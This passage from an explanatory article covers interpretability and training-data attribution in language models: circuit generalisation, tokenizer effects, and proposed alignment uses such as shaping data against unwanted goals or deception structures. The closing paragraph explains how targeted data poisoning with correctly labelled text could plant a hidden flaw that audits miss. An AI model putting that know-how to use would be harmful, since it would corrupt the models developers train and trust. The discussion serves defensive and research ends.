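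This kind of test is better at identifying a mechanism than a particular component. Chen and colleagues found that samples chosen for one induction head affected other induction heads about ten times as much as they affected other kinds of head. They also cite work showing that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Two models trained on different data may therefore do the same computation with different heads, so comparing head numbers is not enough to tell whether they do the same computation.

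These experiments also limit how far researchers can generalise from one model. A circuit found in a model trained on the Pile might be much weaker or absent in a model trained on the 2% of web text that survives DCLM-Baseline. Failures depend on the corpus too. Llama-3 70B, which trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored only 49.6% on the "It's herself who" test. In Renduchintala and Bhatia's experiment, a model less than 1/500 the size reached 78.9% with suitable examples, so Llama's low score isn't evidence of a limit of transformers.

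The tokenizer can affect both the model and the test. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* uses only sentence pairs with the same number of tokens, because a difference in length can skew their probabilities. A claim about a circuit is therefore more useful if researchers report the tokenizer and cleaning steps along with the architecture. Repeating the analysis on a model trained with a different tokenizer and corpus would show which findings are general.

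### Possible uses in alignment

Wang and Murfet hope to use data to stop models from learning unwanted goals. Their example is an agent that learns to find cheese in a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler policy than "go to the cheese", and Bayesian theory can favour a simpler policy even when it earns less reward.

The formula used for the parentheses task shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose the corner policy has a local learning coefficient 10 lower than the cheese policy, and treat lost reward like loss. With $n$ training examples, the corner policy stays ahead as long as its average loss is higher by less than

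$$\frac{10\log n}{n}$$

This is 0.069 for 1,000 examples and about 0.001 for 100,000. With more data, training would eventually favour the cheese policy, provided the cheese is sometimes outside the corner. If it is always in the corner during training, both policies earn the same reward and training favours the simpler one. Wang and Murfet propose choosing examples that make the unwanted policy more complex, so that it loses this advantage. One of the predicted changes in complexity was wrong in the parentheses task, so anyone using the method for safety would have to check the trained model rather than rely on the calculation.

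They also propose constraining structures directly. If deception or the pursuit of power had a recognisable internal signature, developers could set a target for it and calculate which data would keep it from forming. One of their example targets is that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data.

That example shows how hard it is to specify the right target, since a model with no response to deception might also be unable to recognise a fraudulent email. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the filtering method matters. After being trained to refuse medical questions, models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they refused few ordinary requests. Models trained with document filtering often refused ordinary requests too. Earlier studies that Rathi and Radford cite found that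 removing toxic text made it harder to teach models to handle toxic requests. The two researchers suspect that medicine is easier because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, while toxic text uses words that also appear in other text.

Wang and Murfet acknowledge this specification problem, but think describing desirable structures may still be easier than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. They suggest studying known cases of misalignment to find out what to constrain. They call all these applications prospective, and say the link between susceptibilities and safety outcomes still has to be established. Nobody has yet identified an internal signature of power-seeking that the method could target.

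The same tools could help an attacker plant training text that gives a model a hidden flaw. Chen and colleagues mention this risk, called targeted data poisoning, though they expect attribution to help defenders audit data too. An audit might still miss such an attack, because text without errors can change what a model learns. In the parentheses experiment, every added string had the correct label, yet the additions changed which rule models learned. Those additions would have been hard to hide, since they replaced more than a third of the incorrect strings. But in the grammar experiment, only about 30 sentences in 100 million tokens were enough to change one test score by 35 points. Defenders would therefore have to check each document for errors and also test the trained model on cases where competing rules give different answers.
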